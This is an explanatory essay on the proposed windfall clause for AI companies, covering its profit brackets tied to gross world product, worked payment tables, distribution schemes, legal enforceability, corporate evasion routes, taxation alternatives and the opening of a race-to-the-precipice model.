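Under the windfall clause, the amount a company owed would depend on how its annual profit compared with gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. OpenAI's caps depended on how much each investor had put in. Companies would sign voluntarily, but their promise to donate would then be legally binding. O'Keefe and colleagues set out the proposal in full in 2020, using 1% of GWP as the rough point at which profits become a windfall. They count profit before income tax and offer their numbers as an illustration for others to improve on.

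The name comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a firm could pay out profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it with all of humanity. O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that people at the Oxford institute liked the idea but did little with it because they doubted directors could lawfully make such a promise. O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern in 2018.

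Bostrom's version would have a firm give away every dollar of profit above a fixed dollar ceiling, which leaves it no financial reason to earn more. The ceiling also becomes easier to reach as prices rise and the world economy grows. The 2020 proposal addresses both problems by taking only part of the excess and tying the threshold to gross world product (GWP).

### The windfall function

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to have six properties.

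- Transparency: outsiders can easily work out what a signatory owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause, such as lost jobs and extreme inequality.
- Pre-windfall commitment: signatories pay small sums as they approach windfall profits.
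- Incentive alignment: a signatory is always better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: signatories can still invest and compete with firms that have not signed.

Like an income tax, the windfall function applies each rate only to the profit within its bracket, so the total owed never jumps. If a firm instead owed 10% of all its profits as soon as they reached 1% of gross world product, one more dollar of profit could cost it more than $100 billion, and it would try to keep its profits below that threshold.

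In the table, P is the firm's annual pre-tax profit, G is GWP in the same year, and D is the donation the firm owes.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket | Total owed, D |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (P − 0.001G) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.00009G + 0.2 × (P − 0.01G) |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0.01809G + 0.5 × (P − 0.1G) |

World output will be about $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A firm earning 2% of that would have a profit of $2.56 trillion and would owe:

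- nothing on the first $128 billion
- 1% of the next $1,152 billion, or $11.5 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1,280 billion, or $256 billion

The total is $267.5 billion, which is 0.209% of GWP and about 10.5% of the firm's profit. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of profit. Its last column divides the money equally among 8.3 billion people.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit | Donation owed | Donation as a share of profit | Per person |
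|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $640 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.8% | $0.62 |
| 1% | $1.28 trillion | $11.5 billion | 0.9% | $1.39 |
| 2% | $2.56 trillion | $267.5 billion | 10.5% | $32 |
| 5% | $6.4 trillion | $1.04 trillion | 16.2% | $125 |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | $2.32 trillion | 18.1% | $279 |

The obligation therefore becomes substantial above the 1% threshold. Just below it, a firm gives about the same share of its profit as a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity. Above it, the rate on each extra dollar is close to an ordinary corporate tax rate, on top of the taxes the firm would owe.

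A reader who commented on *FHI Report*, the forum post announcing the proposal, objected that the clause would discourage investment. The reader gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. If corporate tax takes a quarter of the return and the clause takes half, the investor keeps only 5%, probably less than it cost to raise the money. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%, which would still deter investment, but much less. O'Keefe replied that the clause would discourage some innovation, but that its other benefits probably outweighed this.

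The example assumes the firm cannot deduct its donation from its taxable income. US law lets companies deduct charitable gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. If taxable income equals reported profit, a firm's donation under the proposed brackets would exceed that limit once its profits passed about 1.9% of GWP, and the firm would pay tax on the excess.

### Why small payments start early

The payments on profits below 1% of GWP would raise little money and are meant to give everyone practice. A signatory that had paid for several years would struggle to argue in court that it never meant the clause to be binding. Whoever distributes the money would have to set up procedures while the sums were still small, and people are more likely to settle these on their merits before hundreds of billions of dollars depend on them.

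This works only if the firm spends some time in the 1% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues thought profits were unlikely to skip it. If GWP grew by 4.6% a year, a firm whose profits grew by 50% a year would take a little over six years to get from 0.1% to 1% of GWP. A firm whose profits doubled every year would take about three and a half years, which is not long to build an institution that can spend $250 billion a year well.

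### Three ways to distribute the money

The 2020 report sketches three possible recipients.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants where the money would improve welfare most. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. The fund would also give an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue the managers, so that action against misuse of the money would not depend on a state attorney general.

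The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe developed the idea with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's interview, O'Keefe suggested that each trust might cover 100,000 people, which would require more than 80,000 trusts worldwide. A trust could also offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to shareholders.

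The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. An oversight body would create, merge and close the teams. Its board might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

Equal shares are the easiest to defend as fair, but they would be tiny unless profits were enormous. At the 1% threshold, each person would receive $1.39 a year, which might not cover the cost of sending it. A grant-making fund could do a great deal with the same $11.5 billion. Early payments would therefore be good practice for the first and third schemes but of little use to the Windfall Trust, which could hardly start paying people until the firm was well past the threshold. If profits reached 10% of GWP, each person's $279 a year would help the world's poorest people considerably but would still not replace a lost wage in a rich country.

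### What the thresholds mean in dollars

At the 2026 level of world output, the thresholds are $128 billion, $1.28 trillion and $12.8 trillion.

These figures convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Economists also use purchasing power parity, which accounts for lower prices in poorer countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output for the year at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. A firm with a profit of $2 trillion would owe about $156 billion under the first measure but only $18 billion under the second. O'Keefe and colleagues used World Bank figures at market rates, and a signed clause would have to specify which measure applies.

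The clause would also have to specify which edition of the gross world product figures counts. The IMF's April forecast for 2026 was at least $1.7 trillion below its October forecast. For any firm in the 20% bracket, the difference would change the donation by about $3 billion. A dispute over that sum would be small compared with those that a test for AGI could cause, but it could still be worth a lawsuit.

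In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had profits above 0.1% of GWP, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. They gave its profit as $111 billion and Apple's as $59.5 billion. Both figures are after tax, although the clause counts profit before tax. Apple made $72.9 billion before tax that year, still below the threshold. Aramco's pre-tax profit was about twice its after-tax profit, because it pays about half its profit in tax.

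The next table compares pre-tax profits from the companies' annual accounts with the IMF's figures for world output. Aramco's 2022 profit is the largest that any company had reported for a full year by the end of 2025. The other profits are for financial years ending in 2025 or January 2026 and are compared with world output in 2025.

| Company and financial year | Profit before tax | Share of GWP | Would have owed |
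|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2022 | about $305 billion | 0.30% | $2 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $159 billion | 0.13% | $0.4 billion |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | about $140 billion | 0.12% | $0.2 billion |
| Apple, year to September 2025 | about $133 billion | 0.11% | $0.1 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | about $124 billion | 0.10% | under $0.1 billion |

Four technology companies have entered the 1% bracket since O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, though Microsoft is only just inside it. If they had signed a windfall clause, they would already be making the small early payments. Alphabet's profit includes large paper gains on its stakes in other companies, so a clause would also have to specify whether such gains count as profit.

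The two laboratories most closely associated with AGI would owe nothing. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly expected to make no annual profit before 2029, and Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

A profit of 1% of GWP would be about eight times Alphabet's 2025 profit. How soon a firm reaches that level depends on how much faster its profit grows than the world economy. In the IMF's April table, world output rises from $126.3 trillion in 2026 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, or about 4.6% a year. This includes inflation, unlike the 3.1% growth for 2026 reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The next table assumes that world output keeps growing at 4.6% and shows how many years two invented firms, one earning $10 billion in 2026 and the other $150 billion, would take to reach each threshold.

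| Annual profit growth | $10 billion firm: 0.1% | $10 billion firm: 1% | $10 billion firm: 10% | $150 billion firm: 1% | $150 billion firm: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 35 | 52 | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

Young companies often grow 50% a year, but a company that already earns $150 billion very rarely does. The 1% threshold is therefore out of reach for many years unless AI changes what a large company can do, which is roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues intended. The 10% threshold is less plausible, because a firm that kept a fifth of its sales as profit would need sales equal to half of world output to reach it.

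### How AI could transform the economy without triggering the clause

What a firm owes under the clause depends on its own profit, but the benefits of AI may go elsewhere. If several laboratories sell similar models, competition will push prices towards cost. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, which is good for those who still have an income and can afford the products. But workers could lose their jobs to cheap AI just as quickly as to a monopolist's expensive AI, and under competition there might be no windfall to compensate them.

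Firms would owe far less if the same profits were divided among several of them, because the brackets apply to each company separately. One firm earning 4% of GWP would owe about $780 billion. Four firms each earning 1% would owe $11.5 billion apiece, or $46 billion together. Donations would fall by 94% without any evasion, although total profits, and perhaps the number of people out of work, would be the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now close together, so several winners are at least as plausible as one.

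Profits can also go to suppliers. When a laboratory rents computing power, the payment reduces its profit and raises the profits of the cloud provider and the company that made the chips. In 2025 Nvidia made about $140 billion while its customers at the leading laboratories were losing money. A clause signed only by laboratories would not cover that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm broadly enough to include companies that merely use AI, so chipmakers and cloud providers could sign too, but campaigners who focus on companies that talk about AGI might not think to ask them.

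Shareholders can become rich before the company makes a profit. OpenAI's investors and employees, for example, could gain by selling their shares to someone more optimistic. Under a profit-based clause, the company would owe nothing on those gains.

Reinvestment delays payment further. A company with $2 trillion left after its ordinary costs would owe about $156 billion. If it first spends $1.9 trillion of that on research and training new models, and accounting rules let it deduct the full amount immediately, it reports a profit of $100 billion and owes nothing. Spending on data centres reduces reported profit less at first, because companies deduct the cost over several years. Reinvestment may raise later profits, in which case the company would pay then. But a company in a race could keep reinvesting for a decade, which might be when people most need help. O'Keefe and colleagues left the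 accounting rules for later work, partly to avoid penalising prudent reinvestment.

GWP itself could grow quickly. If a firm earns $2 trillion and AI doubles world output to $256 trillion, the firm's share falls from 1.6% to 0.8% and its donation from about $156 billion to $17 billion. There is a case for a smaller donation, since a world twice as rich has more money to solve its own problems and the firm is less dominant in it. That argument fails if the new wealth is concentrated in a few places. Xinhua reports that 32 economies accounted for 95% of global growth in the IMF's October 2026 forecast, down from 54 in the April forecast. The strongest performers had close ties to the supply of AI hardware, while many low-income countries had little connection to it and faced higher energy bills.

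A global threshold can also miss concentration within one country. Voronoi puts US output at $32.6 trillion, so a firm with profits equal to 3% of that would earn about $980 billion. It would be extraordinarily powerful in American politics, but its profits would still be below 1% of GWP and it would owe less than $9 billion.

### Other ways to set the trigger

Revenue is harder to reduce than profit, because a company cannot lower it by spending more. A pledge based on revenue would also apply to a firm that sells a vast amount of AI at thin margins. But a firm can have high revenue and no profit, and a rate that is trivial for one business may be too much for another to bear. A donation of 1% of revenue takes 2% of the profit of a firm with a 50% margin and 20% of the profit of a firm with a 5% margin. If a laboratory sells a model to a cloud company that resells it, the same product also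 counts toward the revenue of both.

O'Keefe came to prefer a trigger based on market value, the total price of a company's shares. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe pointed out that managers can lower reported profits by changing how they spend money, but have little reason to push down their own share price. Market value also reflects expected profits, so the trigger would respond years earlier and would not depend on how much the firm reinvested. If investors pay 20 times pre-tax profit, a profit of 1% of GWP corresponds to a market value of about $25.6 trillion. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company to reach $5 trillion.

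The main drawback is that expectations can be wrong. A firm might owe a large sum at the top of a stock market bubble and have no profit to pay it with. A clause could reduce this problem by using the average share price over several years. Private companies also have no daily share price, and a handful of investors may set their value in a funding round.

Paying in shares would avoid the need for cash, and the OpenAI Foundation's warrant already works roughly this way. But it would be no cheaper for investors. A former equity analyst noted in the discussion of *FHI Report* that a company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell shares to raise it, and one that owes shares can use cash to buy back the same number.

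The analyst also considered a version exempting profits belonging to shares issued after the firm signed. If a company with 80 shares signs and then issues 10 more, the highest rate falls from 50% to about 44% (50 × 80 ÷ 90). That would reassure new investors, but a start-up could sign early, issue so many exempt shares that the clause covered only 1% of the company, and then buy those shares back. O'Keefe replied that later feedback favoured issuing a special class of low-value shares at signing and holding them in trust.

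A trigger based on the whole industry's profit would deal with the problem of several winners. In the earlier example, four firms with combined profits of 4% of GWP would together owe the same $780 billion as a single firm, or about $195 billion each. But the parties would have to agree on which companies belong to the industry and how to separate AI profits from the rest of a business like Google's. A firm's donation would also depend on the success of its rivals, including those that had not signed. An agreement among competitors that links their payments to their combined profits would invite antitrust scrutiny. O'Keefe gave a similar warning about a commenter's proposal for AI firms to compensate one another's shareholders.

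The share of income that goes to workers is closer to what the clause is meant to protect. If that share fell by five percentage points at today's level of output, workers would receive $6.4 trillion less a year. This is 24 times what a firm earning 2% of GWP would donate, so even a triggered clause could leave most of the loss uncompensated. But labour's share would be hard to use as a trigger. Statisticians must estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, their figures arrive late, and the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. It also does not determine which company should pay. It would work better as an additional condition, such as one that doubled the rates on large AI profits after a sustained fall in the share.

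Market value is probably the best replacement for profit if the aim is to capture one company's exceptional success early, and industry-wide profit is the best if it is to share the gains from AI however many companies earn them. A company's own profit has the advantage that companies already have to report it and auditors already check it.

### What a high threshold costs

A high threshold makes the clause cheap to sign because the firm will probably never pay. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost for a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. If the firm earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year, which they assume it would pay forever. They put the expected cost of signing in 2019 at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

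Their formula reduces each payment by 10% for every year of delay. Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion. Both figures are small for a large technology company, but they depend heavily on the assumption that windfall profits are unlikely and 40 years away. A firm that estimated a 10% chance of owing the same sum every year, starting ten years after signing, would face an expected cost of about $207 billion.

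A commenter on *FHI Report* consulted accountants and concluded that a company would probably treat the obligation as a remote contingent liability, which international rules do not require it to disclose. Investors might therefore see little about it in the company's accounts until payment became a realistic prospect, which makes an early promise look even cheaper.

Lower thresholds would make payment more likely and signing more expensive. Suppose GWP stays at $128 trillion and a firm has a 20% chance of eventually earning $500 billion a year, a 4% chance of $2 trillion and a 0.5% chance of $10 trillion, and otherwise earns nothing. These chances are invented. The table, in billions of dollars a year, compares the proposed thresholds with thresholds a tenth as high.

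| Annual profit | Chance | Owed under the proposed thresholds | Owed under thresholds a tenth as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 4 | 76 |
| 2,000 | 4% | 156 | 592 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1,756 | 4,592 |
| Expected payment | | 16 | 62 |

The lower thresholds make the promise about four times as expensive and raise the chance that the firm ever owes more than $50 billion a year from 4.5% to 24.5%. Under the proposed thresholds, more than half the expected payment comes from the 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion profit.

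Focusing on extreme profits may be the right use for a voluntary promise, because governments can tax ordinary success but might struggle to tax a company with profits of $10 trillion. A less extreme outcome, in which AI firms each earn $500 billion and many people lose their jobs, is much more likely on these numbers, and the proposed clause would do almost nothing about it. One compromise would keep the 1% threshold for the 20% rate but raise the rate below it from 1% to 5%. The firm earning $500 billion would then owe about $19 billion, though at 5% the early payments would no longer resemble ordinary corporate giving.

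With a public wealth fund, nobody would have to choose the profit level at which a windfall begins. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one version, the Sovereign Automation Fund, which would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to the public. The fund would benefit from any rise in the companies' combined value, however the gains were divided among them. But it would have to buy its shares at the start, when they may already be expensive, and company boards often resist any investor who tries to acquire more than 10% or 15%. The windfall clause's main attraction is that it costs the public nothing up front, but for the same reason it depends heavily on firms keeping their word later.

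## Whether a windfall clause could be enforced

A company that signed the windfall clause might have to honor it decades later, when it could owe more than $100 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore designed the clause as a contract between the company and a distributor, the body that would receive the money and spend it for the public. If the company did not pay, the distributor could sue. A rival trying to enforce OpenAI's 2018 pledge would have no such contract.

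The distributor has to exist before anyone can sign with it. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a project to set up legal entities for this role. The forms under study include a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, an Islamic perpetual trust.

A distributor could also release the company from its promise, just as OpenAI and Microsoft were free to drop their AGI clause. A distributor owed $156 billion a year might accept $50 billion at once to avoid ten years in court. The drafters could prevent this by requiring a court or a public official to approve any settlement.

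### Whether directors may sign

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, so a shareholder could object that they had no right to promise to give away a future windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues answer this objection mainly with the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts apply the business judgment rule, deferring to directors who act in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the benefit to the company is as vague as goodwill.

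Delaware courts also expect gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case O'Keefe and colleagues found on this, a company had paid for a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the court approved it without deciding which was right. A firm earning 2% of gross world product would owe about 10.5% of its profit in windfall payments, which is not far from these figures. However, it would owe that share every year, and no court has considered a gift nearly as large in dollars.

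The main argument for enforcement is that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were worth little when granted. The comparison is fair on timing, but Facebook got its chief executive's work in return, while a company that signs a windfall clause gets something harder to value.

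The expected benefits are easier recruitment, public goodwill and a lower risk of punitive taxes or nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages, though leading AI researchers may not accept wages that much lower. They also describe how Union Minière, which had made a fortune from uranium in the Belgian Congo, tried to buy political safety in 1946 by offering the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

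### The argument from low probability

The less directors expect a windfall clause to cost their company, the safer they are legally in signing it. O'Keefe and colleagues write that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent", and that a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises. The public gains most if directors sign early and turn out to have badly underestimated the company's prospects.

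That argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion a year, starting ten years after it signed, the clause would have an expected cost of about $66 billion at today's level of world output and a discount rate of 10%. That is 5% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December. If the chance were 1%, the cost would be under $7 billion. Directors could perhaps defend either figure, but they could no longer call the larger one negligible.

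OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors could also justify the clause partly by the good it would do. Alphabet's and Nvidia's directors would have to rely more on the benefit to the company.

The time limit for lawsuits may protect the clause better than the probability argument. Delaware courts normally expect a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to be filed within three years of the directors signing the contract. In Kahn v. Seaboard, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract to charter seven ships for ten years. The court held that each payment under the contract was a legal obligation, not a new wrong. By the same reasoning, shareholders who waited until a windfall was close would probably be too late to sue.

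A shareholder might still ask a court to block the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would fail, because courts rarely take contractual rights away from an innocent third party. But in the Revlon takeover case, the Delaware court blocked an agreement with a friendly bidder that had helped shut out a rival. A distributor should therefore be independent of the directors who sign with it. If a director worked for the distributor, the business judgment rule might not protect the decision.

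English law makes signing a windfall clause easier. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post by John Bridge, then a law student, a court would intervene only if the directors acted in bad faith or no reasonable director could have agreed to the clause.

Chinese law also looks permissive, although O'Keefe and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert in it. Under the version of China's Company Law they examined, companies were to "bear social responsibilities". Courts could not enforce this aspiration, but it favoured corporate giving. China also offers tax deductions for corporate donations, and some local governments reward donors with points towards a social responsibility certificate. These measures do not establish that a Chinese court would make a company pay a windfall to a foreign distributor.

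### What a court could order

A promise of a gift is often unenforceable, because a contract normally requires each side to give something. American courts enforce promises to charities more readily. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, treats a promise to a charity as binding without proof that anyone relied on it, but California and New York still require the charity or a third party to have acted on the promise. The simplest solution is for the distributor to give something in return for the company's promise, either by setting up programmes or by making a small payment.

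If the company has earned the windfall and refuses to pay, the distributor has a strong case, because a court can calculate the debt from the company's accounts and the formula in the contract, then order the company to pay it. The company would gain little by breaching the contract, because the damages would equal the debt plus interest. It might still refuse, hoping to delay payment or settle for less.

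The distributor's position is much worse if the breach comes earlier. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge explains that English courts estimate the chance of a future gain but award nothing for "remote speculation". A judge might well find it too speculative to claim that one company will soon earn 1% of world output.

Suppose a company privately believes it has an 80% chance of earning $2 trillion a year. If it did, it would owe $156 billion a year, which is worth about $1.56 trillion today at a discount rate of 10%. Keeping the promise therefore has an expected cost of about $1.25 trillion. If a judge puts the chance of the windfall at 5%, the damages are only $78 billion. If the company also has an even chance of winning the case, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $39 billion plus legal fees.

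Bridge concludes that a rational company would usually breach, since it would be exchanging a certain payment for only a chance of having to pay the same amount. This argument is too broad, because it also implies that almost every large borrower should default. Borrowers mostly pay because they expect to lose in court and will need credit again. Bridge's objection is much more convincing when a judge is likely to underestimate the loss, as in the example. Even then, a company that simply announced it would never pay might gain nothing, because the distributor could try to keep the contract in force and sue once the profits arrived, so the company would do better to get rid of the technology first.

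Bridge suggests several ways to avoid low damages. A panel of experts could value the loss in place of a judge, but the company would try to appoint sceptics and would know more about its own research than the experts did. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect. Bridge thinks an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty, a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. The statement would undermine the directors' defence, because they could hardly tell shareholders that a windfall was too unlikely to matter after agreeing in the contract that it was realistic.

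A legislature could permit penalties for breaching a windfall clause. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) reports that Delaware now permits penalty clauses in merger agreements. That change does not cover promises to donate, but Delaware could pass a similar law for windfall clauses. The parties could then set a large sum payable for early breach.

A court can also order a company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. English courts may refuse if money would be an adequate substitute, and will not order it if the company received nothing in return for its promise. The parties can request the remedy in their contract, but Bridge doubts that an English court would feel bound by the request. Aggarwal and colleagues find that Delaware courts have deferred to such terms in mergers, which is a reason to prefer Delaware law.

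### Moving the windfall out of reach

A company can also try to arrange its affairs so that it never owes much. Careful drafting would deal with the more obvious methods.

| Method | Reply | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the profit in another company in the group | Bind the parent and add up the profits of every company it controls | Partners that it influences but does not control |
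| Pay the cash to shareholders first | Count profit before dividends; company law also restricts dividends that ignore debts | Little, if the clause is legally binding |
| Buy assets from shareholders at inflated prices | Require good faith and independent valuations | Someone has to prove the fair price |
| Move abroad | Fix the governing law and use arbitration, whose awards most countries enforce | Assets in a country that refuses to cooperate |
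| Merge with a company that has not signed | Bind successors and count the combined profits | The term may put off buyers |
| File for bankruptcy | Courts can dismiss filings by healthy companies; the distributor can hold security | A company that really has failed |

Will Greenman raised the possibility of inflated purchases from shareholders in a comment on Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*. Bridge replied that shareholders are unlikely to own anything worth 0.1% of world output, so a purchase on that scale would clearly be in bad faith.

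Bankruptcy is a limited threat to enforcement. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy filing by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, created to hold claims over the group's talcum powder, because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. A company with windfall profits would not be in distress either. If a signatory did collapse, however, a distributor without security would rank behind the secured lenders.

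The most serious problem is that a company could try to escape its annual payments by selling the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the technology was worth. They are right about an honest sale. At a discount rate of 10%, a system that earns $2 trillion a year is worth $20 trillion. A company that sold it for that price would owe about $5.9 trillion under the proposed brackets, nearly four times the present value of the annual payments it escaped.

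But the owners may know that the technology is worth far more than outsiders think. In an example that Bridge developed from another of Greenman's comments, a signatory's majority shareholder believes that one division has an 80% chance of triggering the clause, and few others agree. The shareholder makes the signatory sell the division to a company not bound by the clause in return for shares, which go directly to the signatory's shareholders. They keep their interest in the windfall, while the signatory reports a modest sale. To undo the deal, the distributor would have to prove what the division was really worth and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

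A term requiring notice of any transfer would give the distributor time to seek an injunction. Without notice, an injunction would be almost useless, because a company can transfer software instantly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends one day's notice for some transfers, which seems very short for such a complex case. Bridge also considers giving the distributor part-ownership of the technology through a trust, so that the distributor's rights would survive a sale. Someone would then have to identify, perhaps years in advance, which of the company's systems would produce the windfall.

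Issuing shares in advance is a better answer. If the distributor already owned 5% of the company, it would receive 5% of the buyer's shares when the division was sold in Greenman's way, without having to prove the division's value or anyone's motives. The directors would also owe it duties as a shareholder.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which the distributor holds bonds that convert into shares only when windfall profits arrive. An independent escrow agent could keep the bonds and release the shares without waiting for a court. The bonds would need a term adjusting them for any division the company gave away, or shareholders could still strip the company of its assets before the bonds converted.

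The company could also write the distributor's rights into its certificate of incorporation and give the distributor a separate class of shares, with a veto over changes to those rights and over major sales. This would restrain future directors more than an ordinary contract, but the shareholders would first have to approve it. In England, the default rules require 75% of the votes to create a new class. Shares issued in advance also have a cost from the first day, so the clause loses much of its appeal to the company.

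None of these terms would stop the researchers from leaving. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and California courts won't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor. If a signatory's best staff built the profitable system at a new company without taking trade secrets, the distributor would have no claim on the new company's profits.

### Whether anyone could compel so rich a company

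In the 2020 critique *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company earning $11 trillion a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause. The drafters have to write it before any windfall exists. Even if they spent $10 million, the company could later spend a million times as much on finding loopholes.

Leike called the numbers made up, and they would be much smaller under the proposed brackets. At today's level of world output, a company earning $11 trillion would owe just under $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid one year's payment. A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since hiring a thousand times as many lawyers would not make an argument a thousand times as good.

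The distributor could also spend more on lawyers than the drafters' budget would allow by paying them partly by results. American states did this when they sued the tobacco companies, and the fees exceeded $8 billion. A claim to $156 billion a year would attract excellent lawyers on similar terms. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in court.

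Leike's argument is stronger outside the courtroom, where a company could spend its money on lobbying, creating new corporate structures or corrupting officials. In a shorter paper, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a firm from deliberately breaking its commitments.

Even a company earning several percent of world output would need electricity, banks and data centres, all of which a government could cut off or seize. It would also need courts to protect its contracts and patents. The greater danger is that its home government would not want to enforce the clause. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the distributor paid everyone an equal share, about 96% of an American company's donation would go abroad. Congress might prefer to tax the money first or to release the company from its promise.

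Competition law could give a company a way out of a windfall clause. If AI companies publicly urged one another to sign, a regulator might treat this as an unlawful understanding, as it might if they copied the stop-and-assist clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the agreements would then be void in the UK. Bridge thinks this unlikely but notes that a successful company might gladly pay a fine to be permanently released from the clause.

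### Taxation as an alternative

A tax solves several of these problems. It applies to companies that never agreed to it, including a new company founded by a signatory's former staff. The tax authority does not have to prove that anyone made a binding promise, and it can often seize assets without suing first. Governments also have long experience dealing with companies that shift profits abroad, though with mixed results.

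But legislators can repeal a tax, and a company with windfall profits could spend heavily to persuade them. In 2017 Congress cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. A change of government does not cancel a contract, and the company cannot change it alone. Taxes are also mostly national, so the country where the company was based would collect most of the money, and countries that had lost jobs to its products might receive nothing.

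If a company is based in a rich country, taxing it is a more reliable way to raise money for that country's citizens than a windfall clause. The clause is worth having mainly for the payments abroad that national taxes are unlikely to fund. A company could be subject to both, but paying both in full might leave it little to invest. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting a fair and broadly legitimate global tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a tax qualifies. That body would also need protection from the company, since a ruling could cancel everything the company owes under the clause.

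### Whether any company has signed

No company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause as of December 2026. No official register of signatories exists, so a private agreement is possible, but a company that signed in secret would not earn the goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile.

The closest precedents are smaller or bind different people. Before it went public in 2004, Google said it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it did so the next year. Technology entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their shares. That promise is easier to enforce than a windfall clause because the money comes from a single sale at a known price, and the founder usually knows within a few years whether there will be any money to give.

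## Whether competing firms would sign a windfall clause

No company has signed a windfall clause, but signing could be in a company's interest. In one model of competition between AI developers, every firm can do better if all of them promise to give away most of the prize for winning. Each firm then has less to gain by winning, so it takes more care, which makes disaster less likely.

### The race model

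The formal work on the clause builds on a five-variable model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and μ.
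- μ is the highest possible capability. The higher it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 to 1, and also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. At e = 0.5, a rival's success is half as bad.

The team with the highest c − s wins. If its AI works, the result is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

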